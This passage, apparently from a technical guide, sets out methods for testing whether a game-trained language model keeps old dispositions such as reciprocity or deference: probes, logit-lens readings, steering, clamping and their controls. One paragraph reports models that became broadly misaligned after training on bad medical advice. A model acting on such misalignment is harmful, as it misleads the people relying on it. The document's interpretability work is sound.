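The confused agent defects after mutual defection, the only outcome it has much experience with, and cooperates or defects with equal probability after any other. Its reciprocity score is the same as the old habit's, so a positive score doesn't by itself show that a habit survived. The learned strategy has the highest reciprocity score, although it retains nothing of the old habit.

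The four separate probabilities are more useful. The old habit keeps the starting checkpoint's order, with the most cooperation after CC, then DC, CD and DD. The confused agent cooperates just as often after its partner exploits it as after mutual cooperation. Real training is unlikely to apply equal pressure after every outcome, so the match won't be this close. With 50 samples for each outcome, the standard error of the starting checkpoint's reciprocity is about 0.06, small enough to detect differences of the size in the table.

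To check for confusion, the tester can ask the agent for the payoffs of each pair of moves and give it other unfamiliar histories, such as one in which its partner alternates between the two actions. If the agent states the payoffs correctly and its cooperation still follows its partner's last move in these histories, confusion is unlikely. The tester should ask the starting checkpoint the same questions, since it may have been confused too.

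A known last round can help separate a learned strategy from an old habit. In the games that Affonso studied, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. If the starting checkpoint still cooperates in the last round, as Claude did, and the trained agent stops, as Gemini did, the agent's cooperation in earlier rounds is probably a new strategy. If the starting checkpoint already stopped cooperating in the last round, this comparison can't separate the two, because the old habit was itself strategic.

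The tester should also have the partner move first in some games, so that a change in the model's belief about what the partner will do can't affect the result.

The best comparison uses checkpoints saved throughout training, each playing the same opponents. If reciprocity starts at 0.55, then falls to 0.40 after 50 updates and 0.25 after 500, that would fit an old habit that is slowly weakening. If it instead falls to zero after 50 updates and climbs to 0.40 by update 500, the agent has probably learned to reciprocate again, and the tester should check the training logs for partners that rewarded reciprocity. However, a quick return could rely on the mechanism that produced the original behavior, and play alone can't show whether it does.

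## Linear probes for a disposition that no longer shows

A linear probe reads a model's activations, so it can look for traces of reciprocity or deference in a model whose behaviour shows neither. But a model has to represent reciprocity to some extent just to follow a story about two neighbours trading favours, so a successful probe may have found the concept rather than a disposition to act on it.

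### Building a probe

The tester starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For reciprocity, the two prompts might be identical except that the partner cooperated in the last round of one and defected in the last round of the other. The action labels should swap meanings in half of the pairs, because otherwise the probe could learn to detect the letter A. For deference, the pair might be the earlier invoice example with a department head in one prompt and an intern in the other. The tester keeps the pairs in which the starting checkpoint yields to one person but not the other, and labels each prompt by whether the checkpoint yielded.

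The tester then runs the model on every prompt and records its activations at one layer and one position. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used middle layers and the prompt's last token (a word or part of one), because information has to reach that position to affect the model's next word. If a model reasons before it moves, its choice may form during the reasoning, so the tester should also record activations just before the move.

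The probe converts these activations into a probability:

P(partner cooperated) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + c)))

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The expression w · h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and c sets the cut-off. Training the probe adjusts only w and c, not the model. The weights define a direction in activation space. Testers can compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

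Finally, the tester tries the probe on games and wordings that were not in its training data. A random split of the prompts isn't enough, since it would put near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. A useful score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### The partner's move, the concept and the choice

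Testers could describe three quite different probes as "probes for reciprocity".

| Target | Label for each prompt | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's past move | Whether the partner cooperated in the last round | The model has taken in the history |
| The concept of reciprocity | Whether a passage describes people returning favours | The model can recognise reciprocity |
| The model's own coming choice | How likely the model is to cooperate next | The activations contain a signal that goes with the choice |

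The partner's past move is the easiest target for a probe. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested Llama 3 8B on 50 pairs of prisoner's dilemma prompts with histories of 5 to 24 rounds. In one prompt of each pair, both players had always defected, and in the other, the opponent had always cooperated. A probe identified the type of history with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer. However, the researchers point out that the two sets were separable by construction, since a probe could succeed just by detecting how often the word "Cooperate" appears. The result shows that information about the opponent's moves is present throughout the model. It doesn't show whether the model keeps track of a mixed history or returns cooperation.

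Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not report a probe for the model's own action. The model's most probable answer was Defect on all 100 prompts, so the probe would have had only one class to learn. An earlier version of their paper reported a signal for the model's action, but it came from mixing data from two versions of the code. A probe on a model that always defects after game training would have the same one-class problem.

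A tester can get around this by using the model's output probabilities. On those 100 prompts, the average probability of Defect was only 0.607, so the probability of cooperating might have varied with the history even though the top answer never did. In the toy model of reciprocity, the scores after cooperation and defection are 1 and −1 at the starting checkpoint, −3 and −5 in the suppressed model, and −4 and −4 in the overwritten one. The difference between the two scores is therefore 2 at the starting checkpoint and in the suppressed model, but zero in the overwritten one. The tester can calculate these scores directly from the output probabilities, without a probe.

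A probe is useful if training cancels the old signal for cooperation only in the last few layers. The output would then show no difference, but the middle layers might still carry that signal. To check, the tester trains a probe to predict how likely the starting checkpoint is to cooperate, then applies the probe to the trained model on the same prompts.

A probe can isolate the starting checkpoint's choice only if that choice sometimes differs from its partner's last move. If the checkpoint always copies its partner, a probe for the choice is also a probe for the partner's last move. The tester needs prompts on which the checkpoint cooperates after defection or defects after cooperation, perhaps because the persona or payoffs are different. If all four combinations of partner's move and checkpoint's choice are equally common, a probe that detects only the partner's move predicts the choice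 correctly half the time. A probe could still succeed by detecting a friendly persona, so the test should use personas absent from the probe's training data.

Labelling whole contexts instead of single choices comes closer to capturing the disposition. Affonso classifies a model as a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and less than 10% after its partner defects. A tester could use the same thresholds to sort wordings by whether the starting checkpoint reciprocates under them, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. Even this probe might only learn to detect situations in which people usually return favours.

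### Knowing without doing

Models often contain information that they don't use well. Sobotka and colleagues had three open models play repeated games against opponents with fixed strategies, and used probes to estimate each opponent's strategy from the model's activations. In about 95% of games, the best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best response would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement. So if a probe can still decode a partner's cooperation from a greedy model's activations, this is little evidence that the model's choices depend on that information.

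A model can also represent what a character would do or believe separately from its own view. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) collected false statements that historical figures would have believed and others that they would have rejected. A probe distinguished the two with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the direction that separates true from false statements, so the two properties are almost unrelated inside the model. A probe trained on stories about reciprocators could likewise detect a representation of what a reciprocator would do in a model that has no tendency to reciprocate.

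A tester can check whether a probe detects the model's tendency to reciprocate or only the concept of reciprocity by scoring it on three kinds of prompts at the starting checkpoint. In the first, the model is about to return a partner's cooperation. In the second, it reads about two strangers who return each other's favours, and in the third, it is instructed to defect against a cooperative partner. A probe for the tendency should score high only on the first kind. If it scores just as high on the story about strangers, it has found the concept.

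### Comparing probes before and after training

To find out what training changed, the tester has to compare the game-trained model with its starting checkpoint. This takes an old probe, trained on the starting checkpoint, and a new probe, trained in the same way on the game-trained model. Applying both probes to both models gives four results.

The old probe's result on the starting checkpoint is the baseline, and if the probe fails there, there is nothing to compare. On the trained model, the old probe shows whether the signal is still readable in its original direction, and the new probe shows whether it is readable in any direction. Running the new probe on the starting checkpoint shows whether its direction already carried the signal before training.

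| Old probe, starting checkpoint | Old probe, trained model | New probe, trained model | New probe, starting checkpoint | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Works | The signal survives in much the same direction |
| Works | Fails | Works | Works | Training removed one copy of the signal and left another |
| Works | Fails | Works | Fails | The signal has rotated, or training built a new one |
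| Works | Fails | Fails | Uninformative | No linear signal is left at that layer, or the probe missed it |

Suppose a model has only two activations, and training rotates them by 90 degrees. Before training, they are (1, 0) after the partner cooperates and (−1, 0) after it defects. After training, they are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe uses only the first number, which is now 0 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A new probe can separate them perfectly using the second number, because the model has lost no information about its partner.

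But rotation alone doesn't show that the disposition survived. If later layers still take their input from the first number, the partner's move no longer affects the choice, and the gain g in the toy model has fallen to zero. If those layers have changed along with the representation, the disposition may be intact. The four results are the same in both cases, so only an intervention on the activations can tell the two cases apart.

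An old probe can also fail because all the activations have shifted together. If the values in the first example become (4, 0) and (2, 0), a probe with its cut-off at zero classifies everything as cooperation. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but it still ranks every example correctly, so AUC is the better score here. Such common shifts can be large. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026), the raw change in activations from alignment training had a cosine of only 0.18–0.39 with the direction for refusing requests, which rose to 0.50–0.86 after subtracting the shift common to all prompts. For reciprocity, the equivalent step is to measure how training changed the activations after a partner's cooperation and subtract the change after a partner's defection.

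### A real comparison: truth and role-play

Sturgeon and colleagues made this two-by-two comparison with truth probes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 30 characters, from Charles Darwin to Gandalf, and trained a new probe on each resulting model. They then scored 14,400 statements with every combination of model and probe. The table gives the average scores. A higher score means the probe rates the statements as more likely to be true.

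| | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Character model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Fine-tuning lowered the average score by nearly the same amount on the old probe (0.351) and the new ones (0.289). These averages don't show whether a probe can still tell true statements from false ones. The probes' accuracy and directions are better evidence of that. All 30 new probes were about 96% accurate, as the old one had been, and their directions had a cosine of about 0.97 with the old one's. Although the models had learned to answer convincingly in character, their representation of truth had hardly rotated.

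Other training rotated the truth direction much more. Sturgeon and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, and the cosine between the old and new truth directions was 0.35–0.58. Even 0.35 is well above chance, since two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine close to zero. Despite the rotation, the old probes still detected the main change. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.48–0.53 on the old probes and 0.16–0.41 on the new ones.

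A deeper form of character training shows why a probe's calibration matters. The researchers measured how much further this training moved false claims towards "true" when the character would have believed them than when the character would have rejected them. At one layer of Llama, the difference was 0.20 on new probes and only 0.04 on the old one. It rose to 0.39 when they kept the old direction but reset its scale using the trained model's own true and false statements, so the old direction still carried the signal but the old scale had hidden it.

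The probe scores also correlated somewhat with behaviour. When challenged, character models stood by about 7% of the claims that scored one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those that scored one above. Testers could similarly check whether a greedy model cooperates slightly more often on prompts where the reciprocity probe scores high. But Sturgeon and colleagues studied truth and did not train any model with game rewards, so the stability they found may not carry over to reciprocity.

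The cosine between the old and new probes needs a baseline too. Two probes trained on different halves of the starting checkpoint's data won't have a cosine of exactly 1, because each fits some noise. If their cosine is 0.8, a cosine of 0.75 between the old and new probes is little evidence of rotation.

### Controls for probes that succeed

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label, so that a probe could only memorise the answers. They then calculated:

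selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random-label task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on labelling parts of speech and 71.2% on the random task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was about as accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

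In a game, the tester could give each payoff table a fixed random label as a control. The same tables have to appear in the probe's training and test data. Otherwise memorising the labels can't help, and even a flexible probe will score at chance on the control.

Probes can also exploit clues that correlate with the label. For instance, cooperation often falls as a game goes on, so a probe might predict the partner's move from the round number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in written reasoning, where success was more common at earlier positions. The study shuffled labels among examples from the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link to the label. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and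 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For games, the tester would shuffle labels among histories of the same length.

Another control trains the same kind of classifier on the facts in the prompt instead of on activations. In the study by Sobotka and colleagues, this control did nearly as well as the probe at estimating an opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of its past moves. It was near chance at identifying the opponent's type, which takes more inference, so the probe had detected something the model computed. The partner's last move is stated in the prompt, so this control would recover it perfectly, and a probe that does the same shows only that the activations still contain that part of the prompt.

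A further check is to train probes on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network still mixes information from earlier words into later positions, so a probe might be able to read the partner's last move from it. If a probe for the model's next choice did as well on the random network as on the starting checkpoint, it would be using features of the prompt rather than anything the model learned in training.

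The most demanding control is transfer to new games. A probe trained on the prisoner's dilemma should also work on hats and coins, or on two analysts who check each other's figures. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) improved transfer for deception and sycophancy in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*. For deception, they had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as characters such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor, and averaged the activations for each character. They then found the main axes along which the characters differed and trained probes on the first three.

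These probes outperformed probes trained on all the activations for most pairs of different training and test datasets, though some did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. If deference divides in the same way, a probe trained to detect deference to a majority could miss deference to a supervisor.

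For reciprocity, the characters might include a loyal friend, a strict bookkeeper and a swindler. Better transfer would make it less likely that the probe depends on the details of one game. But it wouldn't show whether the model itself tends to reciprocate, and persona axes could make that harder to judge because they come from a model playing roles on request.

### Why a failed probe doesn't prove loss

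A probe can fail because the tester chose the wrong layer, position or labels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the well-known example of a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could read the board from its activations with the labels "mine" and "yours", but not with "black" and "white". A deference probe might similarly fail with the label "the other agent answered B" and succeed with "the other agent disagrees with me".

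A model can also store the signal in more than one place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a simple example of a model that stores the same yes-or-no fact y twice, as (y, y). A probe that uses the first number fails if something sets that number to zero, but a new probe can read the fact from the second. In small networks trained on tasks such as matching brackets, Jiang removed the direction that a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

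Iterative nullspace projection repeats this procedure. The tester trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on the remainder, and continues until new probes do no better than chance. Each removal is:

new h = h − (h · u) u

where u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, applied this to six traits that they had requested in the prompt, including using emoji, sounding frustrated and refusing to answer. Removing a trait took 18–23 directions in Llama 3 8B and 26–36 in Qwen2.5 7B. A probe that tracks one of these directions could fail while the others remain.

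The number of directions that must be removed to erase a trait doesn't show how many parts the trait has. In one of Jiang's tasks, networks had to track a single fact, whether the digits so far contained an odd or even number of ones. Erasing that fact took 23 directions in one network, and in others it was still readable after 100 had been removed. Some traits do seem to have distinct parts, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, with cosines between them typically 0.4–0.6 and some pairs nearly unrelated.

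A tester can run the same removal procedure on both checkpoints, with the same prompts and stopping rule. If the tester has to remove 25 directions to eliminate a reciprocity signal from the starting checkpoint and 24 to eliminate it from the trained model, training has probably left most of the signal readable. If the trained model needs only three removed, much of the signal has gone, even if the first probe still scores well.

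A signal may remain in a model even when no linear probe can find it. After Malik and ElSherief removed every direction they could find in Llama, linear probes identified the traits 49–55% of the time, which is about chance, but more flexible classifiers did so 63–79% of the time. Removing 23 directions from one of Jiang's networks reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network still did the task as well as before.

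## Steering and clamping as tests of whether the representation still drives choices

A probe can show that a model's activations contain its partner's last move, but not that this move affects what the model does next. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the choice changes. In the toy model of reciprocity, this measures the gain, g, directly. Suppose the partner has defected, so x is 0, and a researcher sets x to 1 inside the model without changing the prompt. The score for cooperating, ln(P(cooperate) / P(defect)), rises by 2 in the starting checkpoint and the suppressed model but does not change in the overwritten one. The suppressed model will still nearly always defect, so the researcher should compare scores instead of counting moves.

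A brief search found no study that has done this with an agent trained on game rewards. The closest evidence comes from ordinary models playing similar games.

### Reading a choice before the last layer

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows how a choice develops from layer to layer. A model normally converts its activations into a score for each possible next token only after the last layer. The lens applies that final step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

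token scores at a layer = W × norm(h)

Here h is the list of activations at that layer, norm rescales it as the model does before its output, and W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. For a game, researchers keep only the scores of the two actions:

P(cooperate) = e^(cooperate score) / (e^(cooperate score) + e^(defect score))

At the last layer, this equals the model's actual output, restricted to the two actions.

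Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the lens to three models in the prisoner's dilemma. They averaged the results over the 50 prompts from their probe test in which both players always defected.

| Model | Highest P(cooperate) in the late layers | P(cooperate) at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.952 (layer 30) | 0.393 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.970 (layer 77) | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.970 (layer 77) | 0.589 |

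In the 8-billion-parameter model, which nearly always defects in this game, the lens shows defection as more likely up to layer 23. The probability of cooperation then rises to 0.952, and the last layer cuts it to 0.393. This is the clearest example so far of a tendency that is present but suppressed. In the toy model's terms, the last layer lowers the score by roughly 3.4. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score falls by only about 2 after its peak, so cooperation remains more likely.

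The cooperative tendency predates instruction tuning. In an earlier, less controlled version of the experiment, the base model of Llama 3 8B peaked near 0.99 and had no late drop. Assistant training therefore seems to have added the push against cooperation while leaving the older tendency readable. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a similar result after researchers built a steering direction into models' weights. Later fine-tuning restored the original behaviour without erasing the edit.

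None of the models in the table was trained on games, so whether reward training leaves the same pattern still needs testing. Such training could instead act earlier in the network or remove the late rise altogether.

The lens can also give misleading readings. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested it on five kinds of simple question in Gemma 2 2B, and it never produced the right answer in the first 16 layers. Yet a small network trained for the purpose could continue sequences such as the days of the week with 91% accuracy from layer 5. An early reading of "defect" may therefore mean only that the lens can't yet detect the choice. For four of the five kinds of question, the lens was most accurate shortly before the last layer, so some late decline is normal and need not indicate an override.

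Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the output readings rank the models in the same order as how often the models cooperate when reasoning step by step. Their results contradict this, because the 70-billion-parameter model has the highest reading but almost never cooperates when reasoning this way. The readings fit the one-word answers better, where the smallest model defects and the two larger ones cooperate.

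More importantly, a high reading after constant mutual defection looks like a general pull towards the word "cooperate" and isn't reciprocity. The late rise did disappear when the researchers renamed the actions. To study reciprocity, a tester would apply the lens after the partner cooperates and after it defects, then compute the gap between the two readings at every layer. It would be good evidence of suppression if the starting checkpoint's gap lasted through to the output, while the trained model's gap appeared in the late layers and disappeared before the output.

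### Adding a direction or fixing it

Steering and clamping both use a direction v in activation space, here scaled to length 1. Researchers usually find v by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of examples and subtracting one average from the other.

steering: new h = h + αv

clamping: new h = h − (h · v)v + cv

Steering adds the same amount α along the direction v to every prompt's activation. Clamping replaces the activation's component along v with a fixed value c. Suppose v is (1, 0), and two prompts give activations of (3, 4) and (1, 4). Steering with α = 5 gives (8, 4) and (6, 4), so the difference between the prompts remains. Clamping at c = 5 gives (5, 4) for both. If clamping closes the starting checkpoint's reciprocity gap, the information behind the gap probably passed along v.

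The change to x described above is a form of clamping. The tester takes a prompt in which the partner defected and sets the activation along the partner's-move direction to the value it usually has after cooperation. For deference, the tester would swap the values for a department head and an intern. The prompt still contains the real move or title, and later layers can read it again from earlier positions, so the effect may be small even when g is intact. Running the same test on the starting checkpoint shows how large an effect to expect.

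Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a direction for the choice itself in Llama 3 8B. Steering along it at three layers raised P(cooperate) from 0.005 at α = −5 to 0.974 at α = 15, but the model's text had visibly degraded by α = 10. Clamping it at only one position in layer 22 raised P(cooperate) steadily from 0 to 0.925 as c went from −30 to 30, and the text stayed fluent throughout.

However, when they extracted the direction again from three new sets of prompts, the new directions almost matched each other and were nearly perpendicular to the original. The table shows P(cooperate) under clamping for these and for three random directions. Without any intervention, this probability is 0.393.

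| Direction | Clamped at −30 | Clamped at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Extracted again (three versions) | 0.020–0.048 | 0.081–0.506 |
| Random 1 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random 2 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random 3 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the original direction is special because the new directions barely work under clamping and the random ones have inconsistent signs. But the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. With the sign reversed, two of the three random directions move the choice almost as far as the original does. One of these two also works under steering, with P(cooperate) at 0.74 for α = −5 and 0.006 for α = 10. The experiment shows that the choice is easy to move at this layer, but it is much weaker evidence that the original direction is the one the model normally uses.

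The direction also transferred only partly to other games, so it doesn't represent a general disposition to cooperate. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together earn 4 points each, a player who hunts hare gets a guaranteed 3, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Steering "towards cooperation" made the model hunt hare, the less cooperative choice, more often. In a game about choosing an evening out together, only extreme steering strengths had a clear effect, and in a game of pure conflict the researchers found no reliable control.

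### Directions for altruism

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for a broader trait, altruism. They instructed Qwen 2.5 7B to answer 50 moral dilemmas either altruistically or selfishly, and took the average difference between the two sets of activations at layer 20. They then added multiples of this difference to the model's activations while it played six games.

In the Dictator Game, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and up to $55 at a dose of 3. Its explanations also used the word "kind" about once per answer at that dose and almost never without steering.

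Steering away from altruism did much less. The model became slightly more selfish at doses down to −2, but at stronger negative doses it offered more money again in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may already be selfish by default, since its ordinary answers looked much like its answers when told to be selfish. Alternatively, selfishness may have its own direction, so that subtracting altruism doesn't add selfishness. The first explanation fits the weak effect, because a $15 gift can fall by only $15, but it doesn't explain why gifts rose again. That rise may be partly because large doses also made the answers less coherent.

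Lekeas and Stamatopoulos propose that steering upwards amplifies an active process, while steering downwards can only suppress one. But in their own model, steering downwards had the larger effect. A dose of −5 cut P(cooperate) from 0.393 to 0.005, while a dose of 5 raised it only to about 0.51. How strongly a model responds to steering up or down probably depends on its starting level of cooperation and how the researchers built the steering direction.

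A steered model's words are a poor guide to its choices. In a game about making amends for an earlier loss, ratings of the model's altruism tripled as the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, while the amount it offered rose by only half. Sun and Zhang also built a steering direction for forgiveness, and in some games it made the model sound more forgiving but act less forgivingly. Tests of a lost disposition should therefore score the model's choices rather than its words.

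A gift in the Dictator Game can't show reciprocity, because the recipient does nothing. If an altruism direction made a greedy agent generous, this could be the same as raising b in the toy model. Sun and Zhang's direction for expecting altruism from others is more useful here. It changed the model's predictions about other players more than the altruism direction did. If a greedy agent started cooperating under this direction alone, training might have changed its beliefs about its partners and left its own disposition intact.

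### Steerable doesn't mean suppressed

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) sorted 53 traits, including empathy, sarcasm and being collaborative, by how two models responded to steering. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait, and the researchers compared the unsteered score with the average gain at the highest steering strength.

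| Label | Score without steering | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more, generally rising with the dose in at least one layer |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable direction |

In Qwen3 8B, 24 traits were natural, 28 steerable and 1 intractable. In GPT-OSS-20B, 29 were natural, 18 steerable and 5 intractable, with one trait left out because the model would not produce examples of it. These groupings depend somewhat on the cut-offs, since changing the required gain to 5 or 15 points moved up to ten traits per model into a different group.

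The label "steerable" describes how a model responds now, not whether training suppressed the trait. Hyperbole was the most steerable trait in both models. Training may have suppressed a habit of exaggerating, or the models may have only learned what exaggeration sounds like and produce it when steered. Zeng and colleagues did not compare earlier checkpoints or use random directions as controls, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. In the toy model, adding 4 to b would make both the suppressed and the overwritten versions count as steerable, but only the suppressed version would reciprocate again.

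The labels would be more useful if the tester also classified the starting checkpoint and scored the reciprocity gap instead of the amount of cooperation. A gap that was natural before game training and steerable afterwards would fit suppression. A gap that became intractable would suggest loss, but only weakly, because steering can fail for other reasons.

### Creating a behaviour or releasing it

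Strong steering might create reciprocity or cooperation in a model that has no such disposition left. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can happen with a network small enough to work through by hand. Call its two outputs "cooperate" and "defect". Before it cooperates, its four activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0). Before it defects, they are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes:

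first + second − third − fourth, or zero if the result is negative

This unit outputs zero in all four cases, so it plays no part in the network's normal choices. The average difference between cooperating and defecting is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first defecting case gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. That output alone makes the network cooperate, so the intervention produces the expected answer through a unit that the network doesn't normally use.

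Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such routes in real language models of up to 7 billion parameters, using grammar and pronoun tasks. In the unmodified models, at most 0.2% of the successful interventions with average-difference directions relied heavily on individual units outside their normal range. That is reassuring, but the check can miss routes in which only the combination of units is unusual. When the researchers planted hidden routes, it caught at most 2.6% of this kind, compared with 80–94% of those that pushed single units out of range.

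Their results are also a reason to use simple directions rather than optimised ones. When they trained a direction to change the pronoun as effectively as possible, most of its effect came from the more visible kinds of planted route in 81–100% of its successes. A tester who optimises a direction to make a greedy agent cooperate may similarly find a shortcut unrelated to the agent's old habit.

Even without hidden routes, many directions can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some changes to the activations don't affect later layers, so adding such a change to a steering direction leaves the output the same. In their experiments on five traits, adding random perpendicular directions made little difference, though this could also mean that neither the original nor the altered directions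 had much effect. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify the model's own representation of a trait.

One way to answer the objection is to compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same length. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) did this for a direction that existed before preference training. At one dose, steering helped on 11.7% of items and hurt on 1.5%, while a matched random direction helped on 1.5% and hurt on 2.9%. The study also measured how much of the training's effect steering could reproduce:

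recovery = (steered score − untrained score) / (trained score − untrained score)

The score was 0.467 before training, 0.759 after it and 0.584 with steering, so steering recovered 40% of the gain. At the largest dose that passed the study's checks for side effects, it recovered 35%. For a lost habit, recovery is measured from the trained model back toward the starting checkpoint. If the reciprocity gap falls from 46 points in the starting checkpoint to 4 in the trained model, and steering raises it to 25, steering has recovered half of the loss.

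The dose needed to bring a behaviour back also helps show whether it is an old habit or a new one. Suppose the activation along v normally lies between −4 and 6 in the starting checkpoint, and game training has moved it to between −9 and 1. A dose of 5 restores the original range. If the reciprocity gap reopens at that dose, steering has probably released an old habit. If it reopens only at a dose of 40, the activation is far outside its normal range, and the behaviour could easily be new. Testing several doses also guards against overshooting, since *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found across 50 behaviours that a trait strengthens and then weakens as the dose increases.

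Activations can stay in the normal range along one direction and still be abnormal as a whole. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along the curved region that a model's activations normally occupy. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering in a straight line moved the outputs far from the model's usual patterns, while steering along the curved region did not.

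The most convincing reply is to take the direction from the starting checkpoint, before any game training, so that it can't contain anything the games taught. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) used a similar approach to study models trained to answer without a separate reasoning stage. Steering along one direction from the base model reproduced most of the accuracy that this training had added, but steering along a reference direction didn't. The researchers also steered the trained models the opposite way to test whether the gain depended on that direction. The equivalent for a greedy agent would be to restore its gap by adding the old direction, and to close the starting checkpoint's gap by removing that direction.

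A direction from the starting checkpoint still needs a control for the model's general knowledge. The tester can build a second direction from the same checkpoint for the reversed rule used in the fine-tuning tests. If steering with each direction at the same strength makes the model follow the two rules equally well, steering is probably creating the behaviour.

### When steering fails

A failed steering attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because steering is unreliable even for traits a model clearly has. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that the effect varied a lot between behaviours and between prompts. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction clearly separated the two kinds of example.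 *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, however, found that separation did not predict success, so a tester can't rely on it as a check.

The choice of layer may matter more. Billa found that steering works at layers where the logit lens can already decode the answer. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the lens's best accuracy correlated with the largest effect of steering (0.86–0.91). Gemma's middle layers contained the information in a form that the lens could not decode, and steering there had no effect. These tests covered single-word answers, which are more like a choice between two actions than a negotiation.

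*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared two ways to steer a model, using directions extracted from examples and using a small trained adapter. For writing in bullet points, the two did about equally well (0.88 and 0.89). For answering in French or talking like a pirate, the extracted directions did no better than the unsteered model, while the adapter had some success. Failing to steer a model towards reciprocity therefore doesn't prove that reciprocity is gone. Success with an adapter is weaker evidence that the disposition was already there, though, because training the adapter can teach the behaviour.

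Directions also lose strength when researchers move them between related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took directions that improved mathematical performance in later versions of Qwen and Llama models and added them to the base models. The transferred directions gave 28–74% of the improvement that the base models got from their own directions. If an old direction for reciprocity works half as well after game training, the training may have rotated the representation, as in the earlier example with two activations, rather than removed half of the disposition.

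Further training can make a model harder to steer in general. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tracked honesty steering through the stages of OLMo 3 7B. On the branch trained for chat and safety, the steering score fell from 1.8 to 0.3. On the branch trained for reasoning, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4. These effects are small, but they suggest a useful control. The tester can steer both checkpoints towards a trait that the games should not have changed, such as formality. If formality has become just as hard to steer as reciprocity, failing to steer reciprocity is little evidence about reciprocity itself.
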